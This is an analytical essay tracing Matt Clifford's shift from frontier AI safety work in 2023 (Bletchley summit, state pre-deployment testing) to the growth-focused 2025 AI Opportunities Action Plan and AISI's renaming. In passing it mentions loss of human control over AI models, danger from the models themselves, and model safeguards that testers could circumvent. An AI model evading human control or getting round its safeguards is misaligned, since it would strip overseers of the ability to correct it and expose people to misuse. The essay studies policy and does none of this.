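# Matt Clifford's shift from frontier safety to AI opportunity, 2023 to 2025

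## Clifford's case for frontier safety under Sunak, 2023

Matt Clifford is a British technology investor who has advised two prime ministers on artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 he prepared the first international summit on AI safety for Rishi Sunak, a Conservative. In January 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government published his AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations for making Britain richer through AI. In September 2026 he moved to Anthropic, one of the American companies that build the most capable models. British policy moved in much the same direction over those years. Clifford may have changed his mind about the dangers of AI, or he may simply have taken different jobs or come to favour different policies while his view of the dangers stayed the same. What he said in 2023 is the baseline for judging which explanation is right.

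Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which finds ambitious people and helps them build technology companies, and ran it for 12 years. In 2022 he became founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. He resigned from that post over his Anthropic role, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). His interest in AI policy began with an early demonstration he saw a few months before the release of ChatGPT, according to a profile on Magzter, a digital newsstand. He later brokered a meeting between Sunak and Sam Altman, co-founder of OpenAI.

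Clifford's first formal role in AI policy was a modest one, as an adviser on the development of the UK government's Foundation Model Taskforce until ministers found a chair. (Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can be used for many different tasks.) The government press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the taskforce and his role on 24 April 2023. Growth was a large part of the taskforce's purpose. Ministers wanted it to spend on infrastructure and public services, and they argued that safe and reliable models would give the public and business the confidence to adopt AI. Clifford made much the same argument to MPs seven months later.

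Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June. On 10 August, ministers appointed Clifford and the former diplomatic negotiator Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's representatives for the AI Safety Summit (UK government, *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*). In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), published on 7 September under the taskforce's new name, Hogarth listed Clifford as vice-chair of its advisory board. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, whose abilities even their developers do not fully know in advance. Clifford's summit job ended on 10 November, which he said had always been the plan. Asked why he was not staying on, he told MPs that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders".

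### The TalkTV interview

In early June 2023 Clifford appeared on TalkTV, a British news channel, to discuss an open letter that ranked the risks of AI alongside those of pandemics and nuclear war. *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, in The Irish Times, gives the fullest account of his answers. He called the near-term risks "pretty scary" and said people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or to launch large cyberattacks. He said the letter's signatories had a different danger in mind, the creation of an intelligence greater than our own.

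Clifford referred to "two years" in two separate answers. He conceded that computers overtaking human intelligence in that time was at the "bullish end of the spectrum". But he expected models within two years to be capable enough that bioweapons or cyberattacks "could kill many humans – not all humans". He wanted global regulation and said the focus should be on learning how to control the models, "because right now we don't". He also talked about AI curing diseases and making the economy more productive.

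Headline writers dropped most of these distinctions. The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser* presents AI itself as the killer, but Clifford had been talking about weapons that people might make with it. RNA News' *AI could outwit humans in two years, says UK government adviser* presents the timescale he had called bullish as his own warning. Clifford later said that the headlines about AI killing many humans within two years did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister’s adviser warns*. His complaint seems fair as far as emphasis goes, though the phrase about killing many humans and the two-year horizon were both his.

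Reports also conflict on how likely he thought human extinction was. According to Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser*, he put the chance at "zero", but The Irish Times and The Independent both quote him as saying, "I think it is not zero." "Not zero" is almost certainly right, though he gave no number. A complete quotation is better evidence than one quoted word inside a paraphrase, and "zero" would be a strange answer from a man who went on to say that nobody yet knew how to control these systems. The Irish Times and Independent accounts are so alike, however, that they may share a source, so they should not count as independent evidence.

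### Why the next models mattered

Clifford gave his most careful account of the risks on 8 November 2023, six days after the summit closed, in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Asked to define safety, he divided it into two parts. The first was misuse, where people deliberately do harm with AI. It covers what powerful systems can do, who has access to them, and how far to limit that access. The second was how closely a system's actions match its user's intentions, with loss of control as the extreme case of a mismatch.

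Clifford thought the matter was urgent because of the models due in 2024. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then its best model, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. He expected the next generation to have had 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion. He argued that more investment reliably produced more capable models, but that nobody could predict which particular abilities would appear. He added that the finished models would by default be available to almost anyone, including people who "wish us harm".

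He also argued that competition would make long testing harder for companies. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, which it could do because it then had no serious rival in chatbots. Next time, every month of testing would mean a month of lost business. Companies also lacked the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that some tests require. He therefore favoured pre-deployment testing by the state, in which government experts look for dangerous abilities before a developer releases a model.

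In June, Clifford said on television that people could use AI "today" to design bioweapons. He later told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the risk from current models was "relatively low", and that it was an open question whether a model could help plan a biological attack from end to end. The taskforce had spent the summer on the subject by then, which may explain why he was less alarmed. He remained just as worried about future models.

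He also refused to sort risks into long-term and short-term, although he had used that division on TalkTV as the industry's shorthand. He thought all risks should count as short-term because much stronger models were perhaps a year away. He called bias, misinformation and election interference "dimensions of safety" too. Government researchers had shown summit guests a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class. But Clifford acknowledged that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that delegates still disagreed over whether bias and unequal economic effects were safety questions. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, a government question-and-answer page from the same week, he named only misuse and loss of control as the biggest risks.

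### What Bletchley produced, and what bound nobody

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Clifford told MPs that in the summer he would have been satisfied just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. He claimed four further outcomes: a joint declaration, a scientific report, an agreement on testing, and a commitment to two more summits, in South Korea and France.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or failures of control. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed it. The declaration opened with the benefits of AI and also endorsed "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. It created no legal duties, and Clifford described it to MPs as a public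 statement of what the countries thought.

The scientific report was to summarise existing research on AI's capabilities and risks in time for the Korean summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair it. He and his colleagues were to make no policy recommendations.

Clifford's largest claim was that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on pre-deployment testing of their next models for the most extreme risks. The published wording is much softer. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the companies and a smaller group of governments that did not include China "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. Governments noted their "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations happen. No company promised in the statement to hand over a model before release. When the MP Dawn Butler pressed him, Clifford accepted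 that the agreement was not law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered it in good faith.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, was to do the testing. Sunak's government created it out of the taskforce on the second day of the summit in November 2023, as it announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that only the safety work moved to AISI. The work on finding public-sector uses for AI and building British capability stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which separated the safety and growth work that the taskforce had combined.

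AISI had no power to compel anyone. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was "not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Clifford told MPs that three leading developers had already agreed to give it access to their models, though officials were still negotiating the terms. AISI would use the models in the form the public would get, without the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and developers would not log what the testers typed.

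AI companies were inconsistent in giving the AI Safety Institute (AISI) voluntary access to their models. In its third progress report, AISI said it had begun pre-deployment testing. But in 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* relayed reporting by Politico that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released models without first sharing them with AISI, and that only Google DeepMind had given early access. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports the lawmakers' complaint that the company published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring its commitments and that AISI had tested the model.

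Clifford was frank about the summit's limits. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview he gave after returning to Entrepreneur First, the host Jordan Schneider suggested that Bletchley had been the easy part, since it is easy for governments to call a technology important. Clifford thought this fair. He described two layers of agreement: a global one, which he had always expected to be thin, and a thicker one among Western countries. He thought the global agreement was worth having because the opportunity for it was brief. China had felt far behind in AI in the autumn of 2023, which made it readier to talk. Its confidence then returned, and he was unsure that even the Declaration would have been possible by the following May. He called it a small but important step to put some shared language in writing for use when relations became harder.

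Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, came to a similar view in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He thought the event was a good idea, though its agreements lacked detail and it was closer to a conference than a summit. He worried that too much talk of extinction could lead governments to repeat an earlier mistake, when they prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came while ordinary software flaws caused daily damage.

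Clifford took a middle position on that question. He told ChinaTalk that he was not "a doomer on AI in the way that some people are" and that he did not find it very helpful to trade probabilities of catastrophe. He preferred to think in scenarios, some of which he considered likely enough to prepare for, and he thought people who ruled out upheaval on the scale of the Reformation were overconfident. He concluded that even a government that only wanted to regulate AI would need far more expertise than most had.

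### "Only AI that will be adopted is safe AI"

Clifford kept his investor's interest in start-ups while he did this work, writing on the government's question-and-answer page that there was "no more vocal champion for start-ups than me". On 8 November, the MP Katherine Fletcher asked him whether politicians pushing for safety might regulate something they did not understand and stifle innovation. He did not think so. People had often asked him why an entrepreneur would stress safety rather than innovation, and he answered that "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI".

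Fletcher then asked about small firms that could never afford elaborate checks. That, he agreed, was "a huge risk", and it was the reason for putting safety "at the model layer". The reasoning goes like this:

1. People and businesses will take up AI only if they trust it.
2. That trust depends on the safety of the underlying models.
3. A few large companies build those models, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and can afford to have them tested.
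4. A small firm that builds a product on a tested model can rely on that work, so government should leave it alone.

Clifford said that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny" and that everyone else should be free to get on with their work. He praised the government's White Paper of March 2023, which left most AI to existing regulators, and contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. He thought those two tried to anticipate every possible harm "right down to the two-person SME" (small or medium-sized enterprise).

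Clifford offered no evidence that distrust was holding adoption back, which weakens the first step of an otherwise attractive argument that safety and growth need not compete. Other things he said that morning suggest otherwise. Consumers and businesses were already using powerful systems that no government had tested. His case for state testing also rested on the fear that competition would push companies to release too early. If customers really refused AI that nobody had shown to be safe, companies would lose money by rushing, and much of AISI's work would be unnecessary. The argument is stronger in a narrower form, since hospitals, schools and large firms may well hold back without some assurance, and one serious accident could set everybody back. But some unsafe AI will still find plenty of users in the meantime, so the case for testing it has to rest on the harm it could do.

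The second step has a different problem, because on this argument a small firm would be relying on a safety certificate that AISI could not issue. Clifford wanted to "reassure the public that the underlying models are safe". AISI could warn of danger, but the UK government had said in the institute's founding paper that AISI would not designate any system as safe, and that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do.

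Some of the risk also lies outside the model. If the danger is that a model can help someone build a weapon, the model is the right place to look, and Clifford's approach is most convincing here. But unfair treatment of tenants or job applicants depends much more on what a particular business does with the system. Participants in the Bletchley testing session had acknowledged this when they included "deployers and users" among those responsible for safety. Clifford knew that later changes to a model matter too, and had told the same MPs that where customers could fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), testers needed to examine it in that form.

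Some critics suspected that the large companies welcomed rules because they would keep out competitors. Clifford rejected this because the burden fell on the large companies and spared small firms. His answer is good for firms that build applications, but weaker for a newcomer trying to build a frontier model, which would face the same scrutiny as the large companies with less money.

### Scale or kind

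The MPs' main objection concerned existing harms. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, accepted the value of testing frontier models but asked whether ordinary regulators had the legal powers they needed. The previous day's King's Speech, which set out the government's programme of legislation, had contained no AI bill, and Clark reckoned the next chance to legislate would not come until 2025. He asked Emran Mian, the DSIT official beside Clifford, whether the Electoral Commission could act against deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings) in an election campaign. Mian did not know; the department was still considering it. He said the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers. Clark replied that it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if none of them needed even a small change.

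Clifford said the committee should think of AI's impact outside frontier AI as "one of scale rather than one of kind". People could already doctor a photograph of an MP, he said, and AI made this easier and more common. Medicines had to be safe whether a human or a machine had designed them. Regulators might therefore need more people and skills, but they did not need new powers.

This is a sensible rule of thumb and fits his wish to keep new burdens off small firms, but it was a poor answer to Clark's question. Clifford prefaced it by saying that he knew nothing about the Electoral Commission and was assuming it had the power to intervene. Earlier in the session, talking about misinformation and elections, he had warned that AI might amplify existing risks "into a difference of kind as well as magnitude". Clark granted that regulators might have the powers they needed, but said it was "worth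 checking that rather than assuming it". *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a later paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank keen on AI, concluded that many regulators lacked resources and technical expertise, as Clifford had thought they might, and that many also lacked powers.

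## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Downing Street role, July 2024 to July 2025

Clifford took his next government job eight months after his summit post ended. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government after winning the July 2024 election. On 26 July Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked him to work out how Britain could benefit from AI. Kyle wanted his recommendations by September, according to the government press release *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*. In it, Clifford talked about growing the economy and improving people's lives, and did not mention risk.

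### What Kyle asked for

The UK government's terms of reference for the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024) set Clifford four questions and do not contain the word "safety". The questions were how Britain could build a globally competitive AI industry, how AI could raise productivity, how the state could use it to improve public services, and how ministers could strengthen the "enablers" of adoption, such as data, infrastructure, procurement and regulatory reform.

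Kyle addressed safety in a separate written statement the same day, the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). He repeated Labour's promise to legislate on the most powerful models and to give AISI a permanent legal basis. The new rules would apply to a small number of developers and not to those who merely used AI. Clifford had defended much the same division to MPs in 2023, though the companies' part in it was voluntary then.

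The simplest explanation for why the finished plan has little about catastrophic risk is that Kyle had asked for a plan about something else. Clifford's choices within the brief are better evidence of what he thought. The brief covered regulatory reform, which gave him some room, and he used it to write about AISI and the regulation of frontier models.

He was officially lead reviewer for only six weeks, from 22 July to 3 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. Some of the plan's footnotes cite web pages that the drafters consulted in October and December, so work on the text continued after his term ended. The government published the plan on 13 January 2025.

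### Foundations, adoption and a stake in the frontier

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) has three parts. The first covers what an AI industry needs: computing power, data, skilled people and suitable regulation. The second is about adoption, above all in public services, where Clifford wanted departments to look for promising uses, try them quickly and spread the ones that worked. The third is the case for Britain having leading AI companies of its own. All three parts follow four principles: government should side with innovators, become a much better customer for AI, attract private capital and talent, and build on Britain's existing strengths.

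The best-known number concerns the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies. Clifford wanted its capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. In his footnotes, he assumed that AI's computing requirements would keep growing fourfold every year, or roughly a thousandfold over five years. Twenty times the capacity would let researchers train several models a year, but not keep up with the largest companies. He also assumed that by 2030 a pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computing, so the expansion might need only about two and a half times the spending on chips.

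Most of the new computing power was to come from private companies. To attract them, Clifford proposed "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get faster planning approval and easier access to electricity. He also asked the government to open at least five valuable public datasets to AI developers, train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, and pay its own technical staff at least 75% of private-sector rates. He put the possible gain from AI adoption at £400 billion by 2030, a figure that warrants some caution because it comes from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK.

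Clifford justified this as an "asymmetric bet" because he thought the risks of investing too little were much greater than those of investing too much. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still gain from using existing systems and from its investment in infrastructure and people. If progress continued, a stake in advanced AI could decide whether Britain had any say over it.

This argument rests on the forecast he gave MPs in 2023, that models will probably become far more capable soon. He concluded then that the state must be able to test them, and in the plan that it should own a share of them. These conclusions are consistent, since a government can do both. But in his bet he weighs only the downsides of spending too much or too little, not the harm that more capable models might do.

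The last of Clifford's 50 recommendations was to create UK Sovereign AI, a new government unit. The unit would choose areas of AI research that mattered to Britain and back companies working in them. It could invest directly, form joint ventures, find sites for data centres, offer access to public data, and persuade founders to move to Britain. In return, the country would get part of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. Clifford compared this approach with that of Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, which steered investment towards chosen industries. He doubted that the market alone would pay for a new challenger to the leading companies.

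He gave the unit no budget and did not explain how much influence a stake of a given size would buy. He also did not address a conflict of interest. The government would be testing frontier models through AISI while making money from some of the companies that built them. Ministers might not welcome a bad test result for a national champion in which the government held a stake.

### "All 50 recommendations"

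Ministers announced that they would take forward "all 50 recommendations", in a press release that the UK Atomic Energy Authority republished. In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), however, they marked 47 recommendations "Agree" and two "Partially agree", and gave no verdict on one.

The first partial acceptance concerned a copyright-cleared collection of British media that AI developers could license for training. Ministers promised only to consider what role government might play. The second concerned visas for graduates of leading foreign AI universities. Ministers replied that several other routes were already open to these graduates. The only recommendation without a verdict was number 24, on copyright reform, for which the government noted only that it had launched a consultation. The technology lawyer Kate Deniston, in *What is the impact of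 the new “AI Opportunities Action Plan”…*, counted 48 agreements, presumably because she included recommendation 24.

Ministers also sometimes answered "agree" while committing to less than Clifford had asked for. He wanted a ten-year investment commitment for computing, and they offered a ten-year "roadmap". He wanted to require every regulator to report annually on how it had helped AI growth, but ministers said departments would "request" reports from regulators with significant AI work. They accepted UK Sovereign AI too, but left direct investment off their list of what it would do. In the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), Kyle nevertheless promised that the new team would work with the agility of the Vaccines Task Force.

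### What the plan has on safety

Clifford gave safety real weight in the plan, but he counted it among Britain's advantages in the AI business. Near the start he listed four British strengths: research talent, start-ups, the frontier companies with offices in London, and leadership on AI safety through AISI, together with flexible regulation. He called these "crucial prerequisites" and thought the plan would not be credible without them.

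In Recommendation 23, Clifford asked the government to keep supporting AISI and help it grow, so that it could expand its research on testing models, on basic safety and on society's resilience. He added that ministers must quickly make clear how they would regulate frontier models, but he proposed no rules himself. He did not say whether testing should become compulsory, which models a law should cover, or what should happen if a model failed. Taylor Wessing also noted in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) that the plan did not deal with possible AI legislation in detail. In their reply, ministers went further than the recommendation, promising to consult on legislation covering "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models and saying they intended to make AISI a statutory body.

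Clifford's one condition for any such law was that its top priority should be to preserve the skills, trust and collaboration that AISI had built up. This is understandable, since AISI depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models, and a clumsy law might have damaged that goodwill. But he did not discuss the possibility that a law guaranteeing access would have made goodwill less important.

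The plan contains nothing about biological weapons, AI-assisted cyberattacks or loss of control, the dangers Clifford had described in 2023. The closest it comes is a sentence about protecting citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI", which he followed with a warning against blocking AI's potential. In the third part he predicted that systems able to take an objective, plan and act would arrive "very soon". This was an obvious place to raise loss of control, but he instead discussed the economic consequences and the influence that would go to whoever decided how such systems behaved and how to make them safe.

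Kyle's brief explains the lack of draft rules better than it explains this silence. Clifford had told MPs that only safe AI would be adopted. On that view, a serious accident would threaten growth, so a growth plan should address the risk. The plan does include a milder version of the argument. He wrote that good regulation and assurance (independent checks that a system works as its maker claims) could speed up adoption, and recommendation 29 called for government-backed tools to carry out such checks. This partly fills a gap in his 2023 position, when he wanted the public to trust models that AISI could not certify as safe.

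The other recommendations on regulation mostly concern growth. Clifford wanted UK copyright rules on text and data mining (the computer analysis of large bodies of work that AI training involves) to be at least as competitive as the European Union's. He asked for more money for regulators' AI skills, official guidance that regulators should enable safe innovation, and more "sandboxes", in which firms try out new products under supervision. In Recommendation 30, he asked ministers to rethink the wider set of research institutions, including the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI.

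Clifford's boldest idea comes under recommendation 28. If regulators still did too little to promote innovation, the government should consider a central body with a higher tolerance for risk. This body could license trials of AI products that override a sector's normal rules, and it would take on the liability. He asked for evidence first and then a small pilot. Deniston worried that such a body could weaken regulators when they protected people's rights in ways that limited innovation. Her worry is reasonable, because a regulator that can be overruled for excessive caution has a reason to be less cautious, even if the override is rarely used.

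### His 2023 evidence and the plan compared

The table sets the plan against what Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November 2023.

| Subject | Evidence to MPs, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of frontier models | Government experts should test them before release | AISI should continue this work and grow | Kept |
| Burdens on small firms | Scrutiny should fall on the few companies building the most powerful models | Britain should preserve its "pro-innovation" regulation | Kept |
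| Public computing capacity | Computing power is one ingredient of a strong AI industry | Capacity should rise at least twentyfold by 2030 | New |
| Regulators' duties | Regulators may need more people and skills, but not new powers | They should also promote AI and report on how they do it | Changed in emphasis |
| "AI makers and takers" | An open question about the concentration of power | A national goal for Britain | New |

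He kept the policy on testing but changed the reasons he gave for it. In 2023 he had cited misuse and the commercial pressure to release early. In the plan he praised AISI as a growing source of international influence for Britain and wanted it to stay attractive to leading researchers. These are good reasons to fund an institute, but they would apply equally to a successful institute in another field.

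In 2025, as in 2023, Clifford wanted to spare small firms new rules. He now also wanted the government to buy from them, through quick, small contracts for trials and payments to start-ups that got through successive rounds of bidding.

The computing target was new, but the idea behind it was older. At the 2023 hearing, Emran Mian, rather than Clifford, made the case for public supercomputers. Clifford took up the subject in his interview with ChinaTalk after the summit. He thought it smart for Britain to have some computing power that it could direct to national priorities whatever happened to market prices, but he did not think it needed to be "very large", and he had start-ups and academics in mind. The plan is more ambitious, but he still expected publicly controlled computing to be the smallest part of Britain's supply, so this looks like a larger version of the same idea rather than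 a reversal.

His policy changed most on regulators. The request for more funding fits his earlier view that they might need more capacity but not new powers. The central body does not fit that view, because it would need new statutory powers and would use them to set aside existing protections. In 2023 he had wanted to leave small firms alone because they were "not doing something unusually dangerous". That is a reason to spare them new burdens, but a much weaker reason to lift existing ones from products such as drones and driverless cars, both of which he hoped to speed up. These products can hurt people however safe the underlying model is.

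The last row is the most revealing because Clifford used almost the same words in 2023 and in the plan. In 2023 the chairman asked which subjects had caused most difficulty at Bletchley. Clifford's answers included what he "very crudely" called AI takers and AI makers. He said very few companies could afford to build the largest models, and they were all in the United States, London or China. He asked where this left the global south, and whether this concentration was right if the models were as powerful as their makers claimed. In the plan he wrote that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker".

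If Britain succeeds in becoming a maker of AI, one more rich country joins the makers and the global south's position does not change. Clifford could reply that he was now advising one government, whose job is to look after its own citizens, and that a wider spread of makers is still an improvement. He also wanted a British stake partly for the influence it might bring over AI's "values, safety and governance", so safety was still part of his reasoning. But he no longer asked whether a handful of makers should hold so much power, and adding Britain to them does not answer that question.

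### Six months as the Prime Minister's adviser

On the day the plan came out, Starmer made Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser, an unpaid post reporting to both the Prime Minister and Kyle. The UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025) lists his duties, which do not include safety: helping the AI industry grow and spread, attracting talent, acting as an ambassador to AI companies, and strengthening Britain's "sovereign" capability.

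He still kept a formal link with safety work. In February 2025 the UK government's register of his interests listed him as a member of AISI's advisory board, a seat he had held since 3 November 2023, the day after the summit closed. In one of the conditions of his new post, officials called him AISI's vice-chair and wrote that they did not expect the two roles to conflict. The register does not record how often the board met or what he did on it, so the seat is evidence that he had not cut himself off from safety work, but of little else.

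His public remarks as adviser were about growth. At London Tech Week in June 2025 he warned that Britain would lose out to other countries if it was "slow to adopt AI", according to Tech.eu's *AI job apocalypse not "helpful framing", says UK prime minister's AI adviser*. He wanted British companies to build the technology so that the country would export AI services as well as import them. The previous month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Clifford did not think talk of AI destroying the job market was a "helpful framing", and preferred to ask how AI could give everyone in Britain "superpowers" at work.

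Clifford called the framing unhelpful, which does not mean he thought the forecast was wrong. In the plan he had accepted that AI would replace some jobs, and he had told ChinaTalk that nobody could predict the labour market awaiting a child who was then six. He had also said that any good future would include people who felt able to direct these tools. That last view probably explains another remark from Tech Week, reported in City AM's *No jobs in 30 years?*. Replying to Elon Musk's prediction that nobody would have a job in 30 years, Clifford said the question was really "about control". He then talked about AI that helps people do their jobs, so he seems to have meant workers' control over their tools. He was probably not repeating his 2023 warning that people did not yet know how to control the models.

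Later that month he announced that he would leave at the end of July, less than seven months into a post due to last a year. He explained on LinkedIn that a relative was ill and needed more of his time, as Nugent reported in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI* (2025). He stayed on as chair of Entrepreneur First and ARIA, and said he intended to spend his career "making AI go well for the UK and the world". Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* (2025) cited a Sky News report that his decision was not due to a policy disagreement. Nothing in the public record suggests one, and the timing makes one less likely. About a week earlier, ministers had set aside £2 billion for his plan, including up to £500 million for UK Sovereign AI, according to The Stack's *UK PM's AI tsar is stepping down, what comes next?*. The £2 billion also covered AISI.

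Starmer replaced him with Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, who would split her time between the institute and Downing Street. DIGIT reported that her job was to help Britain gain the benefits of "transformative AI" and prepare for its impacts.

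## The wider British turn and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute

Clifford's plan was part of a wider change in British AI policy. Between 13 January and 14 February 2025, Starmer set out a new purpose for that policy, Britain refused to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, and Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute. Clifford had not recommended the refusal or the new name.

Starmer launched the plan with a speech, *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). He said the Conservatives had been right to create AISI and promised to build on it, but added, "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market." The implied criticism was a little unfair to Sunak, whose ministers had also wanted their 2023 taskforce to spend money on infrastructure and public services. But Labour wanted to present the plan as a break with the past, and in that day's press release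 the UK government called it "a marked move from the previous government's approach".

Some of Starmer's speech plainly came from Clifford. Starmer asked whether Britain would be an "AI maker or AI taker", and his warning that the far bigger risk was being left behind resembles Clifford's asymmetric bet. But Starmer wanted a growth policy before Clifford had recommended anything, and said he had asked for the review within days of taking office.

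### The refusal in Paris

The Paris summit of February 2025 belonged to the series that began at Bletchley. Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed a closing statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but Britain and the United States did not. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but complained that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration, whose vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry.

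Observers disagreed about what the refusal meant. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact told the BBC that Britain risked its credibility as a leader on trustworthy AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found it hard to tell what ministers objected to. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The Law Gazette wrote that Britain and the United States had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", with Britain finding the text too vague. The defence think tank RUSI suggested in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that Britain might even be defending the legacy of Bletchley.

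Britain's complaint that the Paris statement lacked practical clarity is weak, because Britain had hosted and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was not binding. Its complaint about security is stronger. The Bletchley text warned of catastrophic harm, whereas the Paris statement, as the BBC describes it, focused on access, transparency and sustainability. The refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that ministers had lost interest in dangerous models. It may also have suited them to stay close to Washington, and Downing Street's denial does not settle that.

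### From "Safety" to "Security"

Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, three days after the summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to research crimes committed with AI, including the making of child abuse images. AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

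Kyle gave his reasons in the speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that AISI's staff were scientists and that it was not their job to decide what counted as bias or discrimination. He reported that people could get round the safeguards of every model AISI had tested. He had told the institute to test models from any country and to share the results with allies but not with the public, and he assured companies that testing was not a barrier to market access. He argued that businesses would use AI only if they could trust it, which is close to what Clifford had told MPs in 2023.

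On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, arranged by UK Sovereign AI, the unit Clifford had recommended a month earlier. The two sides would share ideas on using AI in public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would explore how its Claude models could help government agencies and would keep working with AISI on testing. The government announced no shareholding in the company, but it was now seeking growth through a firm whose models it also tested. This was a milder form of the conflict of interest that Clifford's plan had not addressed.

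Clifford later joined Anthropic, but the government did not mention him in connection with either the agreement or the renaming. Kyle did not name him in the press release, the speech, or the statement and letter he sent to Parliament ten days later. Clifford may still have been consulted about the new name, since he worked for both Starmer and Kyle and sat on AISI's advisory board. But the decision was Kyle's, so it is not evidence that Clifford had changed his mind.

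### What Kyle dropped and what he only renamed

Kyle promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". On 24 February he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on" (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

On bias, this is hard to reconcile with the earlier record. Sunak's government launched AISI in 2023 to examine the whole range of risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to loss of control, and government researchers demonstrated a biased model to guests at Bletchley. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle wrote only that AISI's work "doesn't centre on" these subjects. He could reply that such work had never been central, but dropping a minor part of the work is still a change.

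The reference to freedom of speech may have been meant for an American audience. Three days before Kyle spoke, Vance had said in Paris that American AI would not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship".

Research on bias was clearly cut, but some other research on social harms continued. In its January 2026 progress report on the Action Plan, the UK government counted a study of AI-driven persuasion, published in the journal *Science*, among AISI's achievements. It also listed "societal resilience" among the areas it was paying AISI to expand.

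Ministers kept loss of control in the institute's work but left it out of the press release. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, which quoted the release at length, reported a "significant shift" in the institute's mission under the subheading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security". It reported that AISI would now be dedicated to countering cyber threats. Yet Kyle had said in Munich that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could "undermine human control", and he called the loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) "catastrophic". He also repeated to Parliament a warning from Bengio's international report that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

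The renamed institute's remit was therefore close to the two-part definition of safety that Clifford gave in 2023. The Bletchley summit had already concentrated on catastrophic risk, and Kyle made that emphasis a formal limit on the institute's work.

### The critics and the government's case

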